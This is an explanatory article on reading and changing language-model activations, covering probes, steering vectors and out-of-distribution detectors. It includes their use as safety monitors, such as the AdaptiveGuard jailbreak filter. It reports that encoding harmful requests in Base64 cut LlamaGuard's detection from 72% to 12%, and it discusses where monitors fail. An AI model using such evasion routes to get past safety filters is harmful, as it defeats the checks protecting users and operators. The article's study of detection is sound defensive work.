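# Reading and steering neural network activations: out-of-distribution detection, probes and activation steering

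## What are activations, and what can be done with them?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. The network passes each input through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists of numbers from the previous ones. These intermediate lists are the network's activations. People don't normally look at the activations, which the network computes anew for each input using parameters that stay fixed after training.

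Anyone who runs the model can read its activations and change them before the next layer uses them. Three families of methods use this access. Out-of-distribution detection compares an input's activations with those of familiar inputs to find out whether the input is unusual. Probing trains a small classifier to read information from activations, such as whether a request is harmful. Activation steering changes activations to change what the model does. All three have much the same appeal, because a model's output may show only part of what the network computed to produce it.

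### From a sentence to the next word

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that predicts text one piece at a time. Given the unfinished sentence "The jacket arrived on Monday, but it does not", a transformer predicts the next piece. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) divides this process into five steps.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two publicly downloadable models with a vocabulary of 201,088 entries. A lookup table then turns each token number into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. At this stage, "Monday" gets the same vector in every sentence.

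Then come the layers. Each has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "it" can pick up that the thing in question is a jacket. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each computes a vector of the same length and adds it to the existing one. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, write the result as

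$$x_l = e + \sum_{i=1}^{l} \delta_i$$

where $e$ is the token's starting vector, $\delta_i$ is what the $i$-th part added, and $x_l$ is the running total after $l$ parts. This running total is the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final token, "not", and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. "Fit" presumably gets a high probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the sentence and runs the network again to get the next one.

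Because each layer adds its output to the stream, an engineer can add a vector of their own in the same way. If they do this after layer 20, layer 21 receives the sum, with nothing to mark which part came from the engineer and which from layer 20. An engineer who copies the stream at the same place gets the sum of everything the earlier layers added.

A model's activations can be pictured as a grid with a column for each token, a row for each layer, and a vector in each cell. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a viewer built on this grid that lets users read or edit any cell. The logit lens, one of the older ways to read a cell, applies the model's final step to a vector from the middle of the network. This gives a guess at the next token before the remaining layers have run.

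The grid gets large quickly, and none of its numbers comes with a label. In gpt-oss-120b, each cell holds 2,880 numbers and there are 36 layers, so a single token produces 103,680 numbers if one counts only the stream after each layer. A thousand-token prompt produces about 104 million. Vector lengths range from 2,880 to 8,192 across the 18 open models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). Kimi K3, a much bigger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 93 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*.

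Some of the newest models no longer keep one plain running total. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 lets later layers take a weighted mix of earlier results, and DeepSeek V4 widens the stream. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, every token has four parallel streams. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that a typical part of a layer effectively uses about two of them, and that the dominant one changes from layer to layer. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out. So "the activation at layer 20", which is clear for gpt-oss, is slightly ambiguous for DeepSeek V4, where a method's user has to decide which stream to read, or whether to join all four.

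### Comparing, reading and changing a vector

What can an engineer do with the vector at one cell of the grid, such as the one for the last token of a user's request at a middle layer?

The engineer can compare the new activation vector with reference vectors that the same model produced, at the same layer, on familiar inputs. This requires examples of ordinary use, but not of the problems the engineer hopes to detect. The result is a measure of how far the new vector is from the reference vectors, often the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the reference vectors vary in each direction. The engineer can't tell from this number why an input is unfamiliar. A request in Welsh and an attempt to build a weapon might both score high if the reference data contained neither.

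Reading a label from the vector takes more preparation, because it requires examples labelled with the right answers. For example, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and ran a model on each question with both answers. They copied the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token and fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, to predict whether the answer was factual. A classifier trained on activations like this is called a probe. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and returns a score for the label.

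Changing the vector requires contrasting examples. Braun describes training data in pairs, where one text shows the wanted behaviour or property and the other shows its opposite, such as "I am happy today because it is sunny" and "I am not happy today because it is sunny". Subtracting the activations of one text from those of the other removes much of what the two share. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) applies this method to the way a model approaches a scientific problem. It keeps the problem fixed, varies the approach, and takes the difference in activations at each of the 61 layers of the model Kimi 2.6. The average of such differences can serve as a steering vector, which the engineer adds to the stream while the model runs. Steering changes the model's behaviour but doesn't measure anything, so someone still has to check how the behaviour changed.

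### Do concepts correspond to directions?

A weighted sum can detect a concept only if the concept varies along some direction in activation space, and adding a vector can strengthen a concept only under a similar condition. Both rely on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits the traditional form of this hypothesis into two claims: that every concept a language model represents lies along a one-dimensional line, and that an activation is a sum of a few such concepts from a very large set. The set can contain more concepts than the activation has dimensions. A space of 2,880 dimensions has room for only 2,880 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles.

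The idea goes back to word vectors. In some early models, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". This arithmetic was never as reliable as the famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

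The evidence from transformers is better. Lee and colleagues list models in which researchers found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. Interventions support some of these findings. For example, when Anthropic's researchers strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model began writing about the bridge.

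The survey describes OthelloGPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The network represents the board linearly, but in terms of "my stone" and "your stone" rather than black and white. Researchers first used linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone, and these were right only 62–75% of the time, which seemed to contradict the hypothesis. Probes for "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99%. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some piece of information, because the researchers may have probed for the wrong concept.

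The days of the week are the best-known counterexample to the hypothesis that models represent each concept as a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in order around a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to solve problems like "two days after Monday". A single direction can't represent a circle. The circle does lie in a plane, though, and Engels and colleagues agree that it is linear in this looser sense.

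They also reported that the circle is continuous, with times of day falling between the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this on good grounds. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days sit 44 to 60 degrees apart, and naming a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation around the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted. The days behave like seven clusters with empty space between them, so steering halfway from Monday to Tuesday probably puts the model in a state that no ordinary text produces.

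The meaning of a direction can also change. Lampinen and colleagues told Google's model Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, after which true and false answers swapped sides along their factuality direction. To test whether the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give, rather than which was true, they refitted it with opposite-day prompts among the training examples, but the answers still swapped sides. When they replayed a conversation about machine consciousness, answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" also swapped sides, while answers to basic science questions mostly did not.

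The strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, is false. The weak version, that some are, is hard to refute because finding a concept that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues propose that any such claim should name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. They also ask researchers to distinguish between a probe being able to decode a concept and the model using it, which are often conflated. Information can be present in the residual stream without affecting the output.

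*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why the best direction for reading a concept need not be the best one for changing it. If someone rescales the activations so that the first number in every vector doubles, a steering vector's first number must also double to have the same effect, but a probe's first weight must halve to give the same score. Steering vectors and probes are therefore different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Engineers have to test a direction separately for each use.

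### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Probes and unfamiliarity measures both return a score, and somebody has to decide which scores should trigger an alarm. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) describe the usual way to catch invented facts, which is to choose a threshold and flag every output whose uncertainty is above it. The same method works for any score. Here is a hypothetical example with 15 requests.

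| Requests | Scores | Flagged at threshold 0.60 | Flagged at threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful | 0.97, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.71 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 10 harmless | 0.93, 0.52, 0.44, 0.41, 0.33, 0.27, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09, 0.04 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 lowers the true positive rate from 100% to 20% and the false positive rate from 10% to 0%.

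AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The five harmful and ten harmless requests in the table make 50 pairs. The harmful request at 0.97 scores higher than all ten harmless ones, and the other four each score higher than nine. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 46 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0.

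Despite the high AUROC of 0.92, anyone who can accept no false alarms catches only one harmful request in five. This is because one harmless request scored 0.93, and the threshold has to be above that score to avoid flagging it. That request lowers the AUROC only slightly because it is one of ten harmless requests.

Larger numbers do not remove the problem. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.95. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests then catches 50% of harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1% the detector catches 22%, and at 0.01% only 8%. If a service handles a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, even the 0.1% setting produces about 1,000 false alarms a day while catching about 22 harmful requests. Real scores rarely follow neat bell curves, so the exact figures will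 differ. But an operator can learn very little from AUROC alone about how a detector will perform when harmful requests are rare. The true positive rate at a stated, low false positive rate is more useful.

### Agents and trajectories

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and instructions, and acts over many steps. Suppose the user from the opening example writes that the jacket does not fit and asks an assistant to send it back. The model writes a command to search the user's inbox. The surrounding program runs the search and puts the order confirmation into the model's input. The model then looks up the shop's returns policy, emails the shop, reads the reply and forwards the return label to the user. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to work this way, interleaving reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The full sequence of messages, tool calls and observations is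 called the trajectory, and it can be long. In the model card for *Kimi K2 Thinking*, an earlier model, Moonshot advertises up to 200–300 tool calls in a row.

Every token in a trajectory has its own column in the grid of activations, including the tokens in the shop's email, which neither the user nor the model wrote. A longer trajectory also gives a detector more chances to make an error. If a detector checks each of 300 harmless steps with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about a quarter of runs of this length.

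## How can activations show that an input is unfamiliar?

Out-of-distribution detection developed around image classifiers, where the problem is easy to see. A classifier trained on handwritten digits returns a digit from 0 to 9 for any picture at all. The probability it assigns to that digit can be very misleading as a sign of whether the picture is familiar. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a digit classifier given random noise assigned an average probability of 91% to its chosen answers.

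### What the output probabilities leave out

Like a language model, a classifier computes scores, called logits, and applies the softmax function to turn them into probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the highest probability for each input and treated a low value as a sign that the input was unfamiliar. The digit classifier usually gave real digits a higher probability than the 91% it gave noise, so the method separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and researchers still use the maximum softmax probability as a baseline.

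The baseline did much worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. One network, trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, had an average confidence of 93% on words from weblogs, and the baseline's AUROC was only 0.61.

Part of the trouble is the softmax function itself, which depends only on the differences between logits. In a two-class network, logits of 10 and 5 give probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, and so do logits of 3 and −2. If familiar inputs tend to produce large logits, the softmax throws that information away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

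$$-E(x) = \log \sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$ and $E$ is the "energy", a term from physics. The score is about 10 for the first pair of logits and about 3 for the second. In a real example from the paper, a classifier of everyday objects gave a familiar image a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a photo of a house number 0.99. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

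Most papers in this field set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. They call this miss rate the false positive rate, or FPR95, because they count familiar inputs as the positives. On six sets of unfamiliar images, the energy score lowered the average miss rate from 51% to 33%. Miss rates at this threshold make a detector look better than it would be in a busy service, where false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs would be far too many.

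### Distance from the nearest class

The energy score is still computed from the logits. In a network with ten classes and 512 activations in its last hidden layer, this reduces 512 numbers to ten, which can lose information that doesn't help tell the classes apart. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measured unfamiliarity from the activations themselves, which researchers in this field call features.

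Their method starts with the training images. For each class $c$, it averages the feature vectors $f(x_i)$ of the $N_c$ images in that class. It then measures how the vectors scatter around their own class means, pooling all $N$ images into one covariance matrix:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top$$

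The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new image to the nearest class is

$$D^2(x) = \min_c \big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

The detector flags the image if this number exceeds a threshold. The engineer can set the threshold at the value that 95% of familiar images stay under.

Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary distance because the inverse covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ accounts for how much the features vary. Suppose a class has mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is farther from the mean than (0, 1.5) in ordinary distance, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, while (0, 1.5) is 3 standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore larger for (0, 1.5).

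| Point | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3² / 2² = 2.25 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5² / 0.5² = 9 | 3 |

So (0, 1.5) is the more unusual point. When features are uncorrelated, the calculation counts standard deviations along each axis and combines them using Pythagoras' theorem. When features are correlated, the matrix also makes the calculation sensitive to unusual combinations of values. Neither a height of 1.90 metres nor a weight of 50 kilograms is rare among adults, but an adult with both is unusual.

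Why should this distance suit a neural network? Lee and colleagues started from an assumption about the features: within each class they follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), and every class has the same covariance. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $c$ as

$$P(c \mid f) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (f-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (f-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_k)\big)}$$

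Multiplying out the brackets produces a term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ that is the same for every class, so it cancels. The remaining exponent is $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of an ordinary softmax classifier. The cancelled term, which the Mahalanobis distance keeps, grows as the feature vector moves away from the origin. Its absence from the softmax helps explain why softmax probabilities are a poor guide to unfamiliarity.

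Gaussian features lead to a softmax classifier, but the converse doesn't always hold, and Lee and colleagues wrote only that a softmax classifier's features "might" be Gaussian. As supporting evidence, they found that assigning test images to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the network's own softmax.

They then tested the distance on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The softmax baseline missed 68% of the house numbers, and the plain Mahalanobis distance missed 45%. Two additions to the method cut the miss rate to under 4%. One shifts each pixel slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class, which widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The other computes a distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum. Early layers often worked better than the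 last one.

The low figure depends on tuning data that nobody has in practice. Lee and colleagues chose the size of the nudge and the weights of the layers using 1,000 examples of the same kind of unfamiliar image that they were about to test. When they tuned on deliberately corrupted familiar images instead, the miss rate for a network trained on 100 categories rose from 9% to 43% on indoor and outdoor scenes, and from 8% to 58% on house numbers. The softmax baseline missed about 80% of both, so the distance was still a clear improvement, though a much smaller one than with the original tuning.

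### Neighbours and vector lengths

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that the feature vectors in each class failed a standard statistical test of the Gaussian assumption. Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It divides every feature vector by its length, stores the vectors of all the training images, and measures the ordinary distance from a new vector to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour, with $k = 50$ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A large distance means that few training images resemble the new one.

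On the same CIFAR-10 network, the average miss rate was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for the Mahalanobis distance, but the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five test sets. It missed 9% of images of house numbers, compared with 28% for nearest neighbours, but 84% of images of places, compared with 48%. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect might reasonably prefer nearest neighbours because its worst failures are less severe.

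Sun and colleagues attributed the advantage to dropping the Gaussian assumption. But their method also ignored the lengths of the vectors, unlike the Mahalanobis method they compared it with. Müller and Hein (2025) show how much length matters in *Mahalanobis++*. They investigated why the Mahalanobis distance works well for some networks and badly for others that are just as good at classifying. With SwinV2-B, an image classifier that labelled 87.1% of ordinary test photos correctly, it missed 58% of unfamiliar photos. With a less accurate vision transformer, it missed 31% of the same photos.

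If features were Gaussian, the vectors in a class would all have nearly the same length, because random variations across 1,024 dimensions mostly average out. In SwinV2-B, however, the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes. As a result, the distance largely tracked length, with long vectors scoring as unfamiliar and short ones as familiar, whatever the image showed. This is why plain black or single-colour images, which produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, often passed as ordinary photos.

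The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}$$

Rescaling each vector to length 1 turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8). The class means and the covariance must also come from the rescaled vectors, but the rest of the method stays the same. With rescaling, SwinV2-B's miss rate on the difficult photos fell from 58% to 31%. It failed none of the 17 tests with artificial noise and plain images, compared with 10 before.

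Müller and Hein repeated the comparison on 44 networks. Rescaling the vectors lowered the average share of unfamiliar images missed from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 52.7% for the softmax baseline. The nearest-neighbour method also rescales its vectors but missed more images, so the Gaussian assumption seems to have been less of a problem than the lengths. Three networks got slightly worse, including two whose lengths had needed no correction. The best network in the study still missed 17.7% of unfamiliar images.

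The distances to classes other than the nearest are also useful. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) observe that a familiar image tends to be close to one class and far from all the others, whereas an unfamiliar image's distances to the classes are more even. Their score adds the variance of these distances to Mahalanobis++. The pattern is weaker in a network with fewer features than classes, such as a vision transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes.

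### From images to text

A chatbot has no fixed list of classes. Kang and colleagues point out that its possible answers are practically unlimited and that it produces a new probability distribution at every token. The softmax baseline therefore can't be applied unchanged. Distances between activations are easier to adapt to chatbots because they need only vectors and reference data, but the engineer has to decide which tokens and layers to compare.

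One way to represent a whole text as a single vector is to use the vector at the last token, since attention can carry information to it from all the earlier tokens. But that vector is used to predict the next token, so it may retain little about the text as a whole. The other common choice is to average the vectors of all the tokens. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ren and colleagues did this in 2023 with models in which an encoder reads the input, such as an article, and a decoder writes the output, such as a summary. They averaged the token vectors from either the encoder or the decoder. Because the texts weren't divided into classes, they fitted a single Gaussian, with one mean, to the averages from the training texts. They then computed the squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean to each new text's average.

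Detecting unfamiliar inputs is meant to catch failures, some of which can be quite silly. For example, a model that had learned to summarise BBC articles sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

Averaging token vectors can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, one with the vector (1, 1) and one with (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has the vectors (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No token in the second group resembles any in the first, but every text's average is (0, 0), so no method that uses only the averages can tell the texts apart. Hofmann and colleagues use a slightly noisy version of this example to motivate their method, AP-OOD.

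AP-OOD builds on the fact that a squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over directions. For each direction $w$, one works out how far the text's average lies along $w$, subtracts the same quantity for the reference data, and squares the difference. AP-OOD keeps this structure but replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which tokens that point along $w$ count for more. If $z_s$ is the vector at token $s$, the value for the text is

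$$v_w = \sum_s a_s\, w^\top z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top z_s)}{\sum_t \exp(\beta\, w^\top z_t)}$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how uneven the weights are. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens count equally, and with enough directions the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

In the two-token example, let $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$. The tokens of a familiar text give 2 and −2, with weights 0.982 and 0.018, so their weighted average is about 1.93. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text give 0, so their weighted average is 0. Weighted averaging therefore distinguishes the two texts, which plain averaging did not.

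The useful directions aren't known in advance, so AP-OOD learns them from familiar text. Training adjusts the directions so that familiar texts score as close to the reference value as possible. If all the directions shrank to zero, every distance would be zero, so a penalty prevents this. Training doesn't change the language model. Hofmann and colleagues gave AP-OOD as many adjustable numbers as there are entries in the older method's covariance matrix, so its advantage doesn't come from extra size.

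These are the miss rates for the averaged Mahalanobis distance and AP-OOD, tested on a summariser trained on BBC articles and on an English–French translator.

| Unfamiliar text | Vectors from | Averaged Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | Encoder | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | Encoder | 64.0% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | Encoder | 2.4% | 0.0% |
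| Casual dialogues | Encoder | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Summarisation, mean of the four sets | Encoder | 39.7% | 4.7% |
| Summarisation, mean of the four sets | Decoder | 41.5% | 16.3% |
| Translation, mean of eight sets | Encoder | 80.5% | 75.3% |
| Translation, mean of eight sets | Decoder | 84.3% | 70.4% |

The plain average was good enough to recognise Reddit posts and chat, which are very different from BBC news. It did worse on news from other outlets, where the difference is subtle, and this is where AP-OOD's advantage is largest. The paper's main result for summarisation is a drop from 27.84% with the best competing method, a small trained network called Deep SVDD, to 4.67% with AP-OOD.

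In translation, AP-OOD also had the lowest average miss rate, but it still missed at least 70% of the unfamiliar sentences. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under the model's own predictions and ignores hidden activations, missed 77%, fewer than the averaged Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this is because a source sentence has few good translations, so uncertainty about the wording is a useful sign that the input is unfamiliar. An article has many equally good summaries, so a summarisation model may be uncertain even when the input is ordinary.

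The table also doesn't support a general rule for where to read the vectors, because AP-OOD did better with encoder vectors for summaries and decoder vectors for translations. An engineer with a new model has to try several layers and ways of combining token vectors, and preferably test the chosen setup on unfamiliar text that wasn't used to choose it.

All of these models are small and do one job. Hofmann and colleagues also tried a general text predictor, Pythia, but with only 160 million parameters, and they leave large language models to future work. Part of the difficulty with large models is that "unlike the training data" has a much less clear meaning for a chatbot trained in several stages on a vast and often secret collection of text than for a model trained only on BBC articles. Whoever deploys such a chatbot can instead choose reference data, such as a month of normal customer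 questions, and look for inputs that differ from it.

### A filter for new kinds of jailbreak

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) take this second route in *AdaptiveGuard*. Their industrial partner, the toll-road company Transurban, had built a customer assistant on a language model and needed to protect it from jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. Companies often put a separate, smaller model in front of the assistant to block unsafe prompts. One widely used filter, LlamaGuard, caught 72% of 100 harmful requests in plain English, but 12% after Yang and colleagues rewrote them in Base64, which encodes text as a jumble of letters and digits.

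AdaptiveGuard treats an unfamiliar prompt format as a warning sign by itself. Yang and colleagues built it by retraining GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on about 19,000 examples to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. For each new prompt, it averages the token vectors in the second-to-last layer and computes the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the means of the safe and unsafe training prompts. If the smaller distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts, the filter flags the prompt as unfamiliar. It then updates itself on that prompt with LoRA, a low-compute form of training that adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the old ones unchanged.

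The test set had 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, all in plain language, though some were harmful. AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The Mahalanobis distance balanced both rates better than the energy score did. AdaptiveGuard reached its best defence against a new type of attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard with the same training procedure, and it stayed accurate on ordinary prompts. It takes about 0.01 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.1 seconds for the large version of LlamaGuard.

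These results are less general than they look. The filter's training included 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection and rewarded the network for giving them different energy scores from ordinary prompts. The ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, and many jailbreaks are far longer, so the distance may partly reflect length.

More than half of the prompts used to test AdaptiveGuard were jailbreaks, a share no real service would see. The reported figures imply that the filter flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by about 36 to 1. These false alarms matter more for AdaptiveGuard than for a filter that only raises alarms, because it also trains on every prompt it flags. Yang and colleagues ran the update experiments offline, using only jailbreaks that the filter had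 correctly flagged. They didn't test what the filter would learn if most of the flagged prompts were false alarms.

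## When does an unfamiliarity score mislead?

AdaptiveGuard treats an unusual prompt as a sign of an attack. This merges three claims that can be true separately: the input is unusual, the model will make a mistake on it, and the outcome will be harmful.

Unusual inputs can be harmless. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. A guard model, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, flagged none of them as unsafe. When the researchers added Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score, it flagged 98.4%.

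A chatbot can also make mistakes on ordinary questions. It might name the wrong weekday for a date in 1987, an error that rarely hurts anyone. But if it correctly answers a polite question about making nerve gas, the outcome may be terrible, even though the question looks much like chemistry homework.

Whether an unfamiliarity score also picks out mistakes or harm depends on the data.

### Long texts and strange texts

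In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested several scores on four kinds of unwanted text: toxic chat messages, jailbreaks, hateful tweets and spam text messages. The reference data for each kind were 200 to 250 normal texts, and the main model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model.

One of the scores, Input-D²H, combines how much a text's token vectors differ from one another with how far the most attended-to tokens move between layers. It separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but the spam was, on average, about 2.3 times as long as the ordinary messages. When Saghir sorted the messages into bins by number of tokens and drew equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages from each bin, the AUROC fell to 0.530, barely better than chance.

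Saghir's main subject is a different score, a Mahalanobis distance computed from nine numbers that summarise how activations change from layer to layer. (Saghir calls this path through the layers a trajectory, which has nothing to do with an agent's trajectory.) Four of the numbers describe how much the vectors turn between adjacent layers, and a fifth measures the same thing at one early layer. Two track how the variation between tokens changes with depth, and two compare what the attention and feed-forward parts add. These are the AUROCs before and after matching for length:

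| Unwanted text | Input-D²H, all lengths | Input-D²H, matched | Nine-feature distance, all lengths | Nine-feature distance, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

Matching texts by length removed nearly all of Input-D²H's apparent success, but the nine-feature distance still worked for jailbreaks and spam. The matched figures apply only to lengths that both groups share, and for spam Saghir could keep just 30% of the texts. Even so, the check is easy to run and would show how much of AdaptiveGuard's success comes from jailbreaks being long.

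### Why a hateful tweet can look more normal than an ordinary one

The nine-feature distance has an AUROC below 0.5 on toxic messages and hateful tweets, so it tends to rank these texts as less unusual than normal ones.

The features aren't the cause of the distance's poor results. Saghir trained a linear classifier on the same nine numbers, using labelled examples, and tested it on texts held back from the earlier work. After length matching, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.644 on hateful tweets and 0.656 on toxic messages, compared with 0.444 and 0.457 for the distance on the same texts.

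How can features that distinguish two groups produce a backward ranking? Suppose the reference data have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and some other group has mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of that group from the reference mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\big] = \underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu)}_{\text{centre shift}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}C\big)}_{\text{spread}}$$

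This follows from writing $z-\mu$ as $(z-\nu)+(\nu-\mu)$ and expanding the squared distance. The cross terms average to zero because $z-\nu$ does. The mean squared distance is therefore the centre shift plus the spread, so a tightly packed group can score low even if its centre has moved.

If a reference group has two uncorrelated features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its mean squared distance from its own centre is 1 + 1 = 2. A second group, centred at (1, 0) with a variance of 0.25 on each feature, has a mean squared distance from the reference group's centre of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so it looks more normal than the reference group. If both groups follow bell curves, the distance has an AUROC of 0.46, while a classifier using only the first feature gets 0.81.

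This is roughly what happened with the tweets. Compared with ordinary tweets, the held-out hateful ones had a centre-shift term 0.38 higher and a spread term 2.08 lower. For spam, the two terms were 5.09 and 4.34 higher, and the distance correctly marked it as unfamiliar.

Saghir then moved the unwanted texts' feature vectors towards or away from their own centre until both groups had equal spread. The AUROC for hateful tweets rose from 0.444 to 0.545, but for spam it fell from 0.742 to 0.636, because spam's wide spread had been raising it. On a set of toxic online comments, the adjustment gave the toxic group the larger mean squared distance, but the AUROC rose only from 0.467 to 0.488. AUROC depends on how individual texts rank, so correcting a group's average doesn't necessarily correct the ranking. The adjustment also requires labels, so it can't be used to fix the score.

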